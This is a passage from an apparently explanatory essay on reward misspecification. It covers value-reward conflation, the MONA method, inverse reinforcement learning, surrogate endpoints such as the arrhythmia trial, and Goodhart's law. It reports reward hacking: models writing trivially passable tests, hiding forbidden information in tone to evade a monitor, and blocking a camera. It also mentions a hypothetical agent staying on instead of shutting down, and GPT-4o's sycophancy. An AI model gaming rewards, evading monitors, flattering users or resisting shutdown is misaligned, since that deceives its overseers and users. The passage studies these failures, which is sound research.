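The degree of conflation, β, is above 0 and at most 1. The definition also allows r̂ to have a different scale and zero point, since neither affects which policy is best. There is no discounting here, so V measures how much more total reward the agent would get by starting in one state instead of another. In the table below, the common state is the zero point.

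| State | True reward | Value | Mixture with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 979.4 | 48.0 |
| Terminal goal | 1,000 | 990.2 | 999.5 |

The instrumental goal has the lowest reward but almost as much value as the terminal goal, because the agent is only one step away from earning 1,000. Mixing 5% of that value into the reward therefore raises the reward to 48, close to the 50 in the earlier calculation, and in effect counts part of the 1,000 twice.

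Their Theorem 1 generalises the result. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the mistaken reward has a true average of −1, the lowest possible. The proof uses an ε below β/3 and an M above 9/β², which are 1/60 and 3,600 when β = 0.05. These bounds are conservative, since the agent already gets stuck when M is 1,000.

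In the theorem, the environment is chosen after the mistake, to make that mistake disastrous. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a small mistake is disastrous in every environment, or even in every version of this one. With M = 1,000 and ε = 1/100, the agent gets stuck only if β is above about 0.011, so a mixture with 1% of the value would do no harm.

### Where the trap might occur

Marklund and colleagues think designers should worry about environments where the agent can't often visit the states with high reward, but can often visit other states that have high value and a reward well below average.

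The video game Montezuma's Revenge has both. The player climbs a ladder on the way to a key, and completing the level ends the game, so there is no more reward to earn. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play it using a reward learned from human feedback. The learned reward was high in places where people expected progress, and the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. (Marklund and his co-authors also prove that a common way of learning rewards from people's choices can cause conflation.)

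They also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. A human therapist might ask a patient to resist washing their hands for a minute, then for longer periods. If the AI earned a reward for each short success, it might keep arranging short successes, because a cured patient would leave and bring no further reward. The provider would presumably notice and correct this, but the system might then settle on another intermediate step.

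Another of their examples is an agent that people want to shut down. If it gets rewards for steps towards shutting down, it may get more reward by staying on and repeating those steps.

The video game is the only observed case. Theorem 1 covers just the three-state example, and Marklund and his co-authors leave a more general theorem to future work. They say their definition is probably too strict for real systems, where a mistaken reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The two features are therefore a reason to check an environment carefully, but they don't by themselves show that an agent will get stuck there.

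### Leaving the foresight to an overseer

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the reward the designer wrote down, even if the designer would not want that policy. An agent that plans many steps ahead may find a way to earn its reward that nobody intended or can detect. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) suggest an approach called MONA, or "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", in which the agent looks only one step ahead and an overseer judges what will help in the long run. The overseer could be a person or another AI model.

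The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward from an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work. At each step, the agent chooses the action with the highest total of

immediate reward + approval

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. This amounts to a discount factor of 0.

In the three-state example, rewarding a means was a mistake because the agent could collect the reward again and again and add up the results, so it got stuck. Approval also rewards means, but an agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't add up rewards. Suppose its approval for each action is the expected value of the next state, using the values in the table above. At the instrumental goal, moving on earns an approval of 990.2 and staying earns 979.4, so the agent moves on. In the common state, trying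 to move earns about 9.8, because it has a 1% chance of leading to a state worth 979.4, while staying earns 0. The agent therefore follows the best policy.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that this holds generally if the approval is perfect. If the approval instead reflects how well an expert would do from the next state on, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

The MONA paper also proves that an agent with an ordinary long horizon can benefit from influencing every later state and reward, while a MONA agent can benefit only from influencing the immediate result of its action and the reward and approval it receives for that action. A MONA agent therefore has no incentive to prepare a trick that would increase its reward later, but it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action.

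### Experiments with MONA

In each experiment, Farquhar and his co-authors compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning and gave both the same rewards at each step. Only ordinary training credited earlier steps with later rewards.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned some reward if the tests were valid and correct, and more if the program passed them, but nobody checked whether the tests covered the whole problem. Suppose the problem is to determine whether a triangle is isosceles. If every test uses an isosceles triangle, a program that always answers "yes" will pass them all, even though the tests are correct.

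With ordinary training, the model learned to write simple tests that were easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA produced a lower measured reward but better programs. This pattern appeared across ten training runs with each method. The researchers had first told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to learn much more. They think this instruction affected its training in subtle ways.

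In the second experiment, a model rewrote applications to remove information it wasn't supposed to use, then made decisions from the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of the information. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey the information through the tone of the text, which the monitor didn't catch, and its decisions depended on it. When the model was trained with MONA, its decisions didn't depend on the information. At one point the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of the information, and the results were much the same. This suggests that MONA's short horizon made the difference, since the monitor's feedback had little effect on either method.

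The third experiment used a simple grid world with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole added 1 to the reward, and each step subtracted 0.01. The task ended when the camera detected a box going in. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera's view with one box so that it could push both into the hole. An agent that looked one step ahead and received good approval feedback pushed in one box, as intended.

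The researchers then added random errors to the approval and tried different horizons. When the approval was less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all, but a longer horizon also made it more likely to block the camera. Even with large errors, the researchers could find a horizon at which the agent behaved as intended.

Another experiment was inconclusive. Two agents competed in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to collude by taking turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but didn't keep it up, so there was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent.

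### What the overseer may look at

The approval must not depend on what happens after the agent acts. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by having a fixed copy of the model make the decisions from the rewritten applications, and using the results as approval. The model in training again learned to hide the forbidden information in its text, because the copy responded to that information. The short horizon did not prevent this, because the approval brought later results back into the reward.

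Consulting better forecasters can cause the same problem. An overseer might base approval on a prediction market, in which people bet on how well a plan will turn out. If traders notice a trick that will earn the agent a high reward, they will predict success, and the overseer will approve the trick without understanding it.

An experienced teacher could rate the tutoring system's plan for each evening by how much it seems likely to help the student in the long run, without using the student's later exam result. This would keep the system from learning to manipulate the exam over several months, but also from discovering an effective method that the teacher considered useless.

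Farquhar and his co-authors accept this drawback. Their example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. One of its moves looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. In Go, rejecting such a move would only make the program play worse, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward only approximates what people want, a strategy that experts can't understand may be brilliant or may be exploiting a mistake in the reward, and the experts may be unable to tell which.

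MONA also can't prevent a trick that takes only one step. In the programming experiment, a model could write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, without solving the problem. Designers therefore have to divide the task into steps small enough for the overseer to judge. If a tutoring system submitted one plan for the whole year, the overseer could miss a great deal in it.

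A short horizon doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. An agent may still carry out the first part of a trick because that part looks good for other reasons, although Farquhar and his co-authors consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search for tricks. They also give an example in which a longer horizon lowers total reward. An agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the path that is better over two steps turns out badly on the third.

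In January 2025, "MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, on the grounds that the potential harm was limited and better monitoring would usually be enough. It made an exception for cases in which even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable and the designer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. Using an imperfect monitor's verdicts as a reward in ordinary long-horizon training can make matters worse, because the agent may learn to avoid detection instead of giving up the unwanted behaviour.

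## Inferring ends from choices

A designer can let a system learn a reward from people's choices instead of writing the reward by hand. But a choice can look the same whether people want something as an end or as a means.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, whose AI assistant learns what she likes by watching her. Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she likes the taste, the assistant should cook vegetables more often, but if she wants to be healthy, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

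Suppose vegetables lead to good health one step later, ice cream doesn't, and the discount factor is 0.8. The rewards might be as follows.

| | Taste explanation | Health explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Eating vegetables | 3 | −1 |
| Eating ice cream | 1 | 1 |
| Good health afterwards | 0 | 5 |
| Total for vegetables | 3 | −1 + 0.8 × 5 = 3 |
| Total for ice cream | 1 | 1 |

Vegetables are better by 2 under both explanations, so the assistant could watch Alice choose between these two foods for years without learning why she prefers vegetables.

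The two explanations differ only by a shaping term that leaves the best policy unchanged. If good health has a potential of −5 and everything else has a potential of 0, the shaping term subtracts 0.8 × 5 = 4 from the reward for vegetables and adds 5 to the reward for good health. Applying these changes to the taste explanation gives the health explanation.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) examines how far an agent's rewards can be inferred from its actions, which is the aim of inverse reinforcement learning. The paper considers agents that sometimes choose a worse action, but do so less often the worse it is. The frequencies of their choices therefore show how large the differences between actions are. For example, an advantage of 2 could mean that Alice picks vegetables 88% of the time. Even so, for any value function the observer picks,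 exactly one reward function fits both it and the behaviour. With 10 states and 4 actions in each, there are 40 rewards to find, but the frequencies supply only 30 independent numbers because they must add up to 100% in each state. This leaves one free number per state.

An agent that always chooses the best action reveals even less, since its behaviour is consistent with a reward of 0 for everything.

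### A healthier ice cream

Suppose a shop starts selling an ice cream that tastes like the old one but is as healthy as vegetables. On the taste explanation, the new ice cream is worth 1 to Alice, so she still chooses vegetables. On the health explanation, it is worth 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5, so she switches to it. An assistant that accepted the taste explanation might keep serving vegetables to someone who disliked them.

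This is consistent with the shaping theorem, which covers every environment, because the theorem requires a shaping bonus that depends on which state comes next. An assistant that applied the same shaping to the new ice cream would subtract 4 from its reward too, and vegetables would still be the better choice. But the health explanation gives ice cream a reward of 1 whatever it leads to, so a new connection between food and health distinguishes the two explanations.

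A change in how much Alice cares about the future would also distinguish the two explanations. With a discount factor of 0.2, vegetables are still worth 3 on the taste explanation, but only −1 + 0.2 × 5 = 0 on the health explanation, so in that case she would choose the ordinary ice cream.

Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this. An observer can work out rewards up to a constant by watching two agents that share them but have different discount factors, or act in environments where actions have different effects, if the two situations differ enough. A second restaurant with the same menu would add nothing. One with a slightly different menu might help in principle, but small errors in the observed frequencies could then produce large errors in the inferred rewards.

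Watching a single agent can be enough to infer its ends if it has a known, limited time left and the observer knows what the final state is worth to it. For instance, if Alice knew that nothing after this meal would matter, she would choose by taste alone. The agent's actions must also lead to varied enough states.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers an observer who can choose the environments. The number of environments this observer needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies what an observer can learn from two or three agents, including two that share an environment and differ only in their discount factors.

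In practice, an observer seldom knows anyone's discount factor or can be sure that two people have the same rewards. Beliefs also make the inference harder. If Alice doesn't trust the label on the healthy ice cream, she will keep choosing vegetables for her health, and the assistant will wrongly conclude that she likes them. Inferring a language model's preferences from its choices involves the same ambiguity.

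### Three models of a comparison

Designers often collect choices of another kind. They show a person two short clips of a system's behaviour, ask which is better, and look for the reward function that makes the person's answers most probable. To do this they need a model of what the person is comparing. The usual models give each clip a score and set the probability of choosing clip A over clip B at

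1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Three scores are in use:

- **Partial return** is the sum of the rewards within the clip.
- **Bootstrapped return** is the partial return plus the value of the state where the clip ends.
- **Regret** is the amount by which the clip falls short of the best that the agent could have done from its starting state. A lower regret is better, so the model uses its negative as the score.

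*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes the regret measure. When each action has only one possible result, regret equals the value of the starting state minus the bootstrapped return.

They illustrate the problem with partial return by comparing a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall with one of a car that escapes a crash with only a scrape. The table gives made-up numbers for their two clips and for a third, in which a driver on a safe road hits a pothole that was easy to avoid.

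| Clip | Value at start | Partial return | Value at end | Bootstrapped return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds towards the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Hits the pothole | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

Each model ranks a different clip highest. Partial return favours the car that is about to crash, because the crash comes after the clip ends. Bootstrapped return favours the pothole, which does the least damage overall. Regret favours the scrape, because that driver did as well as possible from a bad position.

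Partial return has another weakness. Suppose a robot's only reward is −1 for each step until it reaches its goal, so it hurries. If 2 is added to every reward, each step then earns +1, and the robot would avoid the goal for as long as it could. But the addition raises the scores of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the designer can't tell from people's choices between them which version is right.

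Knox and colleagues tested which model fits people better by teaching volunteers a game about a delivery van. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination, lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and had small costs and gains along the road. After removing people who misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons between clips, made by 50 people. When two clips differed by a fixed amount in partial return, people still tended to prefer the one in which the van improved its position. The regret model gave people's answers a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing.

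That difference is modest, but the rewards learned with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often when the sets of comparisons were small, while both models did well with large sets. The volunteers knew the rewards and had practised on the same map, although the researchers had designed it to make bad driving easy to spot and the best route hard to find. Regret is a less plausible model when people can't recognise good behaviour at all.

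### Mistaking value for reward

Marklund and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that if people choose by bootstrapped return but the designer assumes they choose by partial return, the designer can infer the value function instead of the reward.

The theorem covers very short clips, in which an agent starts in state s and moves to either x or y. The person gives these clips scores of r(s) + V(x) and r(s) + V(y), so the choice depends only on V(x) − V(y). The designer's model gives them scores of r̂(s) + r̂(x) and r̂(s) + r̂(y), where r̂ is the reward that the designer is trying to find. Its prediction depends only on r̂(x) − r̂(y). With unlimited data, the best fit makes the two differences equal. If the comparisons connect all the states, directly or through other states, r̂ must equal V plus a constant everywhere. (The designer's model has to count the reward in the state where a clip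 ends. Otherwise both clips would have the same score and the comparison would be uninformative.)

Alice's assistant makes this mistake if it adopts the taste explanation when the health explanation is true. It then gives vegetables a reward of 3, which is their actual reward of −1 plus the 4 points of health Alice expects from them.

Theorem 3 applies the result to the three-state example, in which an agent can stay forever at an unpleasant step just before its goal. Suppose the agent maximises V as though it were the reward. It then gets stuck whenever

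M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²)

where M is the true reward at the goal and ε is the chance that an attempt to leave the common state succeeds. If half of all attempts succeed, M only has to be above about 2.33. So when value replaces reward completely, the trap no longer needs the very large M and very small ε of Theorem 1.

Longer clips contain more rewards but only one final state, so the designer would recover a mixture of reward and value. This mixture can still trap the agent.

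If people instead choose by regret, a designer who assumes partial return learns the advantage of each action, which is 0 for the best action and negative for the others. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies this error, which is harmless in theory because an agent that maximises the exact advantage behaves as it should. But according to Marklund and colleagues, agents did badly in a set of tasks when the learned advantage was only approximate.

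### The agent on the ladder

An early sign of trouble came from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which trained agents on nine Atari games without letting them see the score. The agents learned from expert demonstrations and from comparisons between clips about 1.7 seconds long. Human contractors made some of the comparisons, but in most experiments a program that knew the real score made them.

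The researchers also trained new agents on reward functions taken from successful runs and no longer updated. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, these agents learned to collect more and more of the learned reward while their real scores collapsed. In the Montezuma's Revenge example described earlier, the agent stayed at the top of a ladder instead of going on to the key. Marklund and colleagues think the learning method had treated anticipated reward as if it were actual reward.

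The ladder is weaker evidence for that explanation than it seems. The fixed reward functions appear to have come from the program's comparisons, which were based only on the points scored within each clip, not on any expectations about the key. Ibarz and colleagues found that rewards learned from short clips were imprecise about timing, which could also explain a high reward just before the agent scored. Human foresight may therefore have played no part in the agent getting stuck on a means.

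The contractors' answers are better evidence. They were told to judge only what they could see in the clip, but they still preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. The resulting rewards trapped agents in repetitive behaviour that achieved nothing. In Pong and Breakout, the human judge cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so an agent could sometimes gain reward by letting the ball past and getting an easy hit after the restart. This kind of judgement can also help. In Beamrider, agents trained on human comparisons played better than agents trained on the program's comparisons, probably because the human comparisons rewarded useful steps.

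The agents persistently exploited the learned reward only when the researchers had stopped updating it. While people kept judging new clips, they could mark down a trick when it appeared. But this requires people to recognise the trick, which is easier in a video game than in five years of tutoring.

### Learning rewards and values together

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes using bootstrapped return in the learning method too. The method estimates a reward function and a value function from the same comparisons. The designer then trains the agent on the reward function alone.

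The method can separate the two functions because every step in a clip adds a reward, but only the final state adds a value. If two clips end in the same state, the values cancel and only the rewards affect the comparison. For example, Alice could compare a month of eating vegetables with a month of eating ice cream that leaves her equally healthy. If she chooses the ice cream, she was probably eating vegetables for her health.

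The method doesn't require people to be right about the future. Suppose a robot on a grid has to reach treasure on the right, and the person judging it wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge will reappear on the right. The person may prefer a clip in which the robot goes left. If the designer assumes that the person's preferences are based on regret, and the robot has the correct map, the robot will infer that there is a large reward on the left. If the designer assumes bootstrapped return instead, the person's mistake goes into the value function, which the designer discards.

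Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under certain conditions. A reward function must represent the person's preferences over complete futures. The person must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. They must also imagine that the clip has no permanent effect on how often each state occurs. Someone who thinks a student may drop out of education for good doesn't meet this last condition, so the theorem doesn't cover their choices.

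Some pairs of clips also need to start in different states. If both clips in every pair start in the same state and the result of every action is certain, a designer could add a shaping term to the rewards and subtract the same potentials from the final values without changing any prediction.

The method also works if people choose by partial return, since it can set every value to 0. But it can fail if they choose by regret and misunderstand the environment. This gap is serious because the van experiment favoured regret over partial return. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a term for the starting state, which would cover regret when the results of actions are certain. However, the extra term could account for the difference between shaped and unshaped rewards even for clips with different starting states, so the designer again could not separate ends from means.

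They tested the original method on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated people. Both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner, but one believed that the robot could pass through walls and come out on the other side. The two made different choices, yet the method recovered nearly the same reward function from each. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That would take 20 hours at 750 comparisons an hour, the rate that Ibarz and colleagues used to estimate human effort. Learning was slower when the simulated person's values were larger, and faster when all the clips ended in the same state. Real people would presumably be harder to learn from, because the simulated ones chose exactly as the model assumed.

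Such accuracy may not be enough. In the three-state example with M = 1,000 and ε = 1/100, the agent gets stuck if the designer overestimates the reward at the instrumental goal by about 11 points, which is only 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. Marklund and colleagues (2025) doubt that anyone will be able to separate ends from means perfectly in people's choices. A designer who can't reach the necessary accuracy could still look for states where an agent might linger and collect far more comparisons there than elsewhere.

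## Short-term measures that stand in for long-term outcomes

A designer could measure how competent students are at work instead of inferring what an exam pass is worth, but that would take five years. Similarly, medical researchers may need many years to find out whether a cancer drug lengthens lives, so they often measure tumour size in the meantime. They call this a surrogate endpoint. Technology companies, which seldom run an experiment for more than two weeks, call their equivalent a proxy metric.

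### Prentice's criterion

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice defined what a surrogate has to do. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, a valid test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. Prentice turned this into conditions that researchers could check. The main one is that once the surrogate is known, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome:

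P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

The surrogate S must also predict the ultimate outcome Y, and a treatment W that changes S must change the average risk of Y.

The main condition is screening off. In the tutoring example, understanding met it but a pass did not.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that a surrogate can mislead even when the treatment works only through it, because something unobserved may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose half of all students are able. Able students have a 0.8 chance of passing and, whatever their result, a 0.8 chance of becoming competent. For the others, both chances are 0.2. In past records, 68% of students who passed became competent, compared with 32% of those who failed, although passing did nothing to make them competent. Now suppose a course of exam tips raises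 everyone's chance of passing by 0.1. Based on the records, we would predict an effect of 0.1 × (0.68 − 0.32) = 0.036, or 3.6 more competent students in every hundred, but the true effect is zero.

Few measures are likely to meet Prentice's condition exactly. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard. Checking whether a measure meets it also requires the data on the ultimate outcome that researchers hoped to do without.

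### The arrhythmia trial

A heart attack can damage the heart's muscle and electrical system. Many patients then have extra beats, in which a ventricle contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that doctors expected patients to benefit from suppressing these beats because the beats reduce the amount of blood the heart pumps and can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that soon kills. Doctors had drugs that suppressed the beats and portable monitors that counted them.

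The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats reduced sudden deaths. According to *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, patients received encainide, flecainide, moricizine or a placebo. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives the results for encainide and flecainide, comparing 755 patients who received either drug with 743 who received a placebo. All 1,498 had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, and had at least six extra beats an hour.

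The researchers stopped this comparison early, after an average of ten months. Patients on the drugs were 3.6 times as likely to die of an arrhythmia as patients on the placebo (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 7.9), and 2.5 times as likely to die of any cause (1.6 to 4.5). The intervals were wide, but even their lower ends meant that the drugs raised the risk of death.

If the drugs had affected survival only through the number of extra beats, and fewer beats had meant a lower risk, the drugs would have saved lives. They must therefore have affected survival in some other way. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* reports that researchers attributed the extra deaths to scars and to parts of the heart that still had a poor blood supply. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome.

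Both papers on flecainide argue that doctors applied the trial's result too broadly. Guidelines came to advise against the drug for many other kinds of structural heart disease, although the trial had enrolled only heart-attack patients, most of whom had not had their blocked arteries reopened or bypassed. The objection is reasonable, but it shows only that the drug's effect on other patients is unknown, not that the number of extra heartbeats is a good surrogate in those patients.

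### Combining several short-term measures

A single measure is likely to miss some of the ways a treatment works. For example, smaller classes may raise earnings partly through social skills that a test doesn't measure. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines several short-term measures into one prediction of the long-term outcome.

The surrogate index method uses two sets of data. The first comes from an experiment in which researchers know who received the treatment and what happened soon afterwards, but not the long-term outcome. The second is a separate set of records that includes short-term and long-term results, but not who was treated. Researchers use the records to work out how to predict the long-term outcome from the short-term measures and people's characteristics before treatment. This prediction is the surrogate index. They then calculate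 how much the treatment changes the index in the experiment.

Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the records, each extra point in mathematics is associated with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and each extra point in reading with a 1 percentage point higher chance. The estimated effect of smaller classes on the chance of finishing school is then 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points. The weights come from the data, so nobody has to judge how much mathematics matters compared with reading.

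The estimate equals the true long-term effect under three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** within the experiment, treatment was random, or as good as random among people with the same recorded characteristics.
- **Surrogacy:** the short-term measures together meet Prentice's condition.
- **Comparability:** people with the same short-term results and characteristics have the same long-term prospects in both sets of data.

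The tutoring system broke the last two when it applied scores from carefully taught students to drilled ones. Nobody could have discovered this from the two datasets alone, because neither records both the treatment and the long-term outcome for the same person.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on an experiment whose long-term results were already known. The experiment evaluated GAIN, a Californian job-training programme, and followed participants at four sites for nine years. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside and ignored who had received training at the other three sites. They then tried to estimate the programme's long-term effect in Riverside from early data on employment, earnings and welfare payments.

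Six quarters of data were enough to produce estimates close to the training's actual nine-year effect on employment. The standard error was also 35% smaller than if the researchers had waited nine years and measured employment directly. A direct measurement would have needed about 2.4 times as many participants to be as precise. The index is more precise because it uses predicted employment instead of the real outcome. People lose jobs in the seventh year for many reasons unrelated to their training, and the prediction leaves out that variation.

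This is a success, but in an easy case, because early employment is the first part of the long-term outcome, while an exam result is not part of later employment. Athey and colleagues also used the nine-year results to judge that six quarters were enough. Those results wouldn't exist yet for a new programme, so they propose a library of short-term measures that have matched long-term results in earlier studies.

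Companies have begun to collect this kind of evidence. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) compared surrogate indices with results after two months in 200 experiments at Netflix. The indices and the two-month results agreed about statistical significance roughly 95% of the time. A rule that always predicted "no significant effect" would have agreed about 79% of the time, because that share of the two-month results wasn't significant. Of the changes that the index would have approved, 79% had a significant positive effect after two months. The index would have approved 65% of all the changes that had such an effect.

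Many companies use a simpler method, the "autosurrogate" described in *Evaluating for the long term* (2026). Analysts take the short-term effect on a metric, perhaps multiply it by a conversion factor, and use the result as the long-term effect on the same metric. Choosing what to do based on the short-term metric can lead to poor decisions. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared rules for deciding which customers to target. A rule based on a surrogate index for 18-month revenue did detectably better than the company's existing practice, but a rule that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not.

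### Four ways a good measure goes bad

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control, which became known as Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

The regressional form can arise whenever a measure is imperfect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will tend to be good players, but their ability will be less exceptional than their height. Or suppose a test score is the sum of skill and luck, and both follow a bell curve with the same spread. Students who score 20 points above average are then, on average, only 10 points above average in skill. An employer who knows this can lower their estimates of the top scorers' skill, but still does best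 by hiring them.

That reassurance depends on the bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the result of pushing a measure to extremes depends on how often very large errors occur. If they are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from errors. Further optimisation may then be useless or harmful, which the paper calls the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law, respectively.

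Extremal failures occur when optimisation leads to conditions in which the old relationship no longer holds. For example, wind speed depends on height in one way in the lowest layer of the atmosphere and in another way above it. An engineer who used the relationship learned near the ground to find the windiest height would choose a height where it no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* considers this kind of failure harder to anticipate than the regressional form, because the change can be sudden and there may be no sign of it in the data.

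In the causal form of Goodhart's law, someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. A teacher who alters students' grades can raise them without teaching the students anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a version that applies to chatbots. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward learned from people's ratings may be higher for longer answers, and training on it may produce longer answers that are no better.

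The adversarial form involves another agent with its own goals. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legendary, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

The forms often occur together. The arrhythmia trial fits the causal form best, since the doctors acted on a warning sign without removing the danger. A company that uses a surrogate index to pick the best of 200 changes also has the regressional problem, because the winner is likely to be one whose effect the index overestimates. Athey and colleagues give an example that is both causal and adversarial. In data from informative advertisements, people who click are more likely to buy, but an advertiser who is paid by the click can use a misleading headline to attract people with no interest in the product. Also measuring how long people stay on the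 website would expose much of this, just as using several different tests makes it harder to teach to the test. However, the advertiser could then try to manipulate that measure too.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

In each of these failures, the measure worked under ordinary behaviour, but optimisation changed the behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this pattern to define reward hacking. A base policy is an existing way of acting, such as how people normally drive. A reward function is a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the states and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

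In one traffic example, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers, and the aim is to minimise everyone's total travel time. Average speed is a good proxy under normal driving, because faster traffic gets people home sooner. But the cars that learned to maximise average speed blocked the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while drivers on the slip roads waited indefinitely.

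Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how well an optimised policy must do:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It is 0 if the two behave identically. If the new policy does only half of the things the base policy does, each twice as often, χ² is 1. If it does only a fifth of them, each five times as often, χ² is 4.

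Suppose the correlation r between the proxy and the true outcome is 0.8, and the proxy has risen by 0.9 standard deviations. If χ², which measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy, is 1, the true gain is at least (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.375. If χ² is 4, the lower bound falls to (0.9 − 1.2) / 0.8 = −0.375, so the true outcome may have worsened even though the proxy rose by the same amount. A designer can therefore subtract a penalty from the proxy for moving away from the base policy, and make the penalty larger when the correlation is weaker.

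The guarantee holds only if the new policy does nothing that the base policy never does. The designer also has to know the correlation, and so must have measured the true reward, or something close to it, under the base policy. A tutoring company, for example, would need to follow some ordinary students into work before it could say how well exam results predicted competence. Even then, the theorem guarantees an increase in the true reward only when the right-hand side is above zero.

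The distance between the new and old policies must also reflect the states they lead to, not just their actions at each moment. Chatbot developers usually penalise differences between the two policies' choices. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time looked similar to the old one by that standard, but the differences accumulated until the patient's blood sugar was far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often each policy reaches each state and takes each action there.

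They tested the penalty in several simulated tasks. The table gives the true reward in four of them, and higher is better. In the chatbot task, a large model of people's preferences served as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
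| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |

In every case, optimizing the proxy alone did much worse than the base policy, while optimizing it with the penalty did better than the base policy. In the pandemic task, though, the improvement was only a small part of what was possible. The figures also use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a designer who could observe the true reward would hardly need a proxy. This is less of a concern because Laidlaw and colleagues report that the method worked over a fairly wide range of strengths.

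The researchers give no figure for training the chatbot on the true reward, because they found that with enough optimisation a chatbot could exploit even the larger model.

### The sycophantic update to ChatGPT

A well-known failure of this kind was OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

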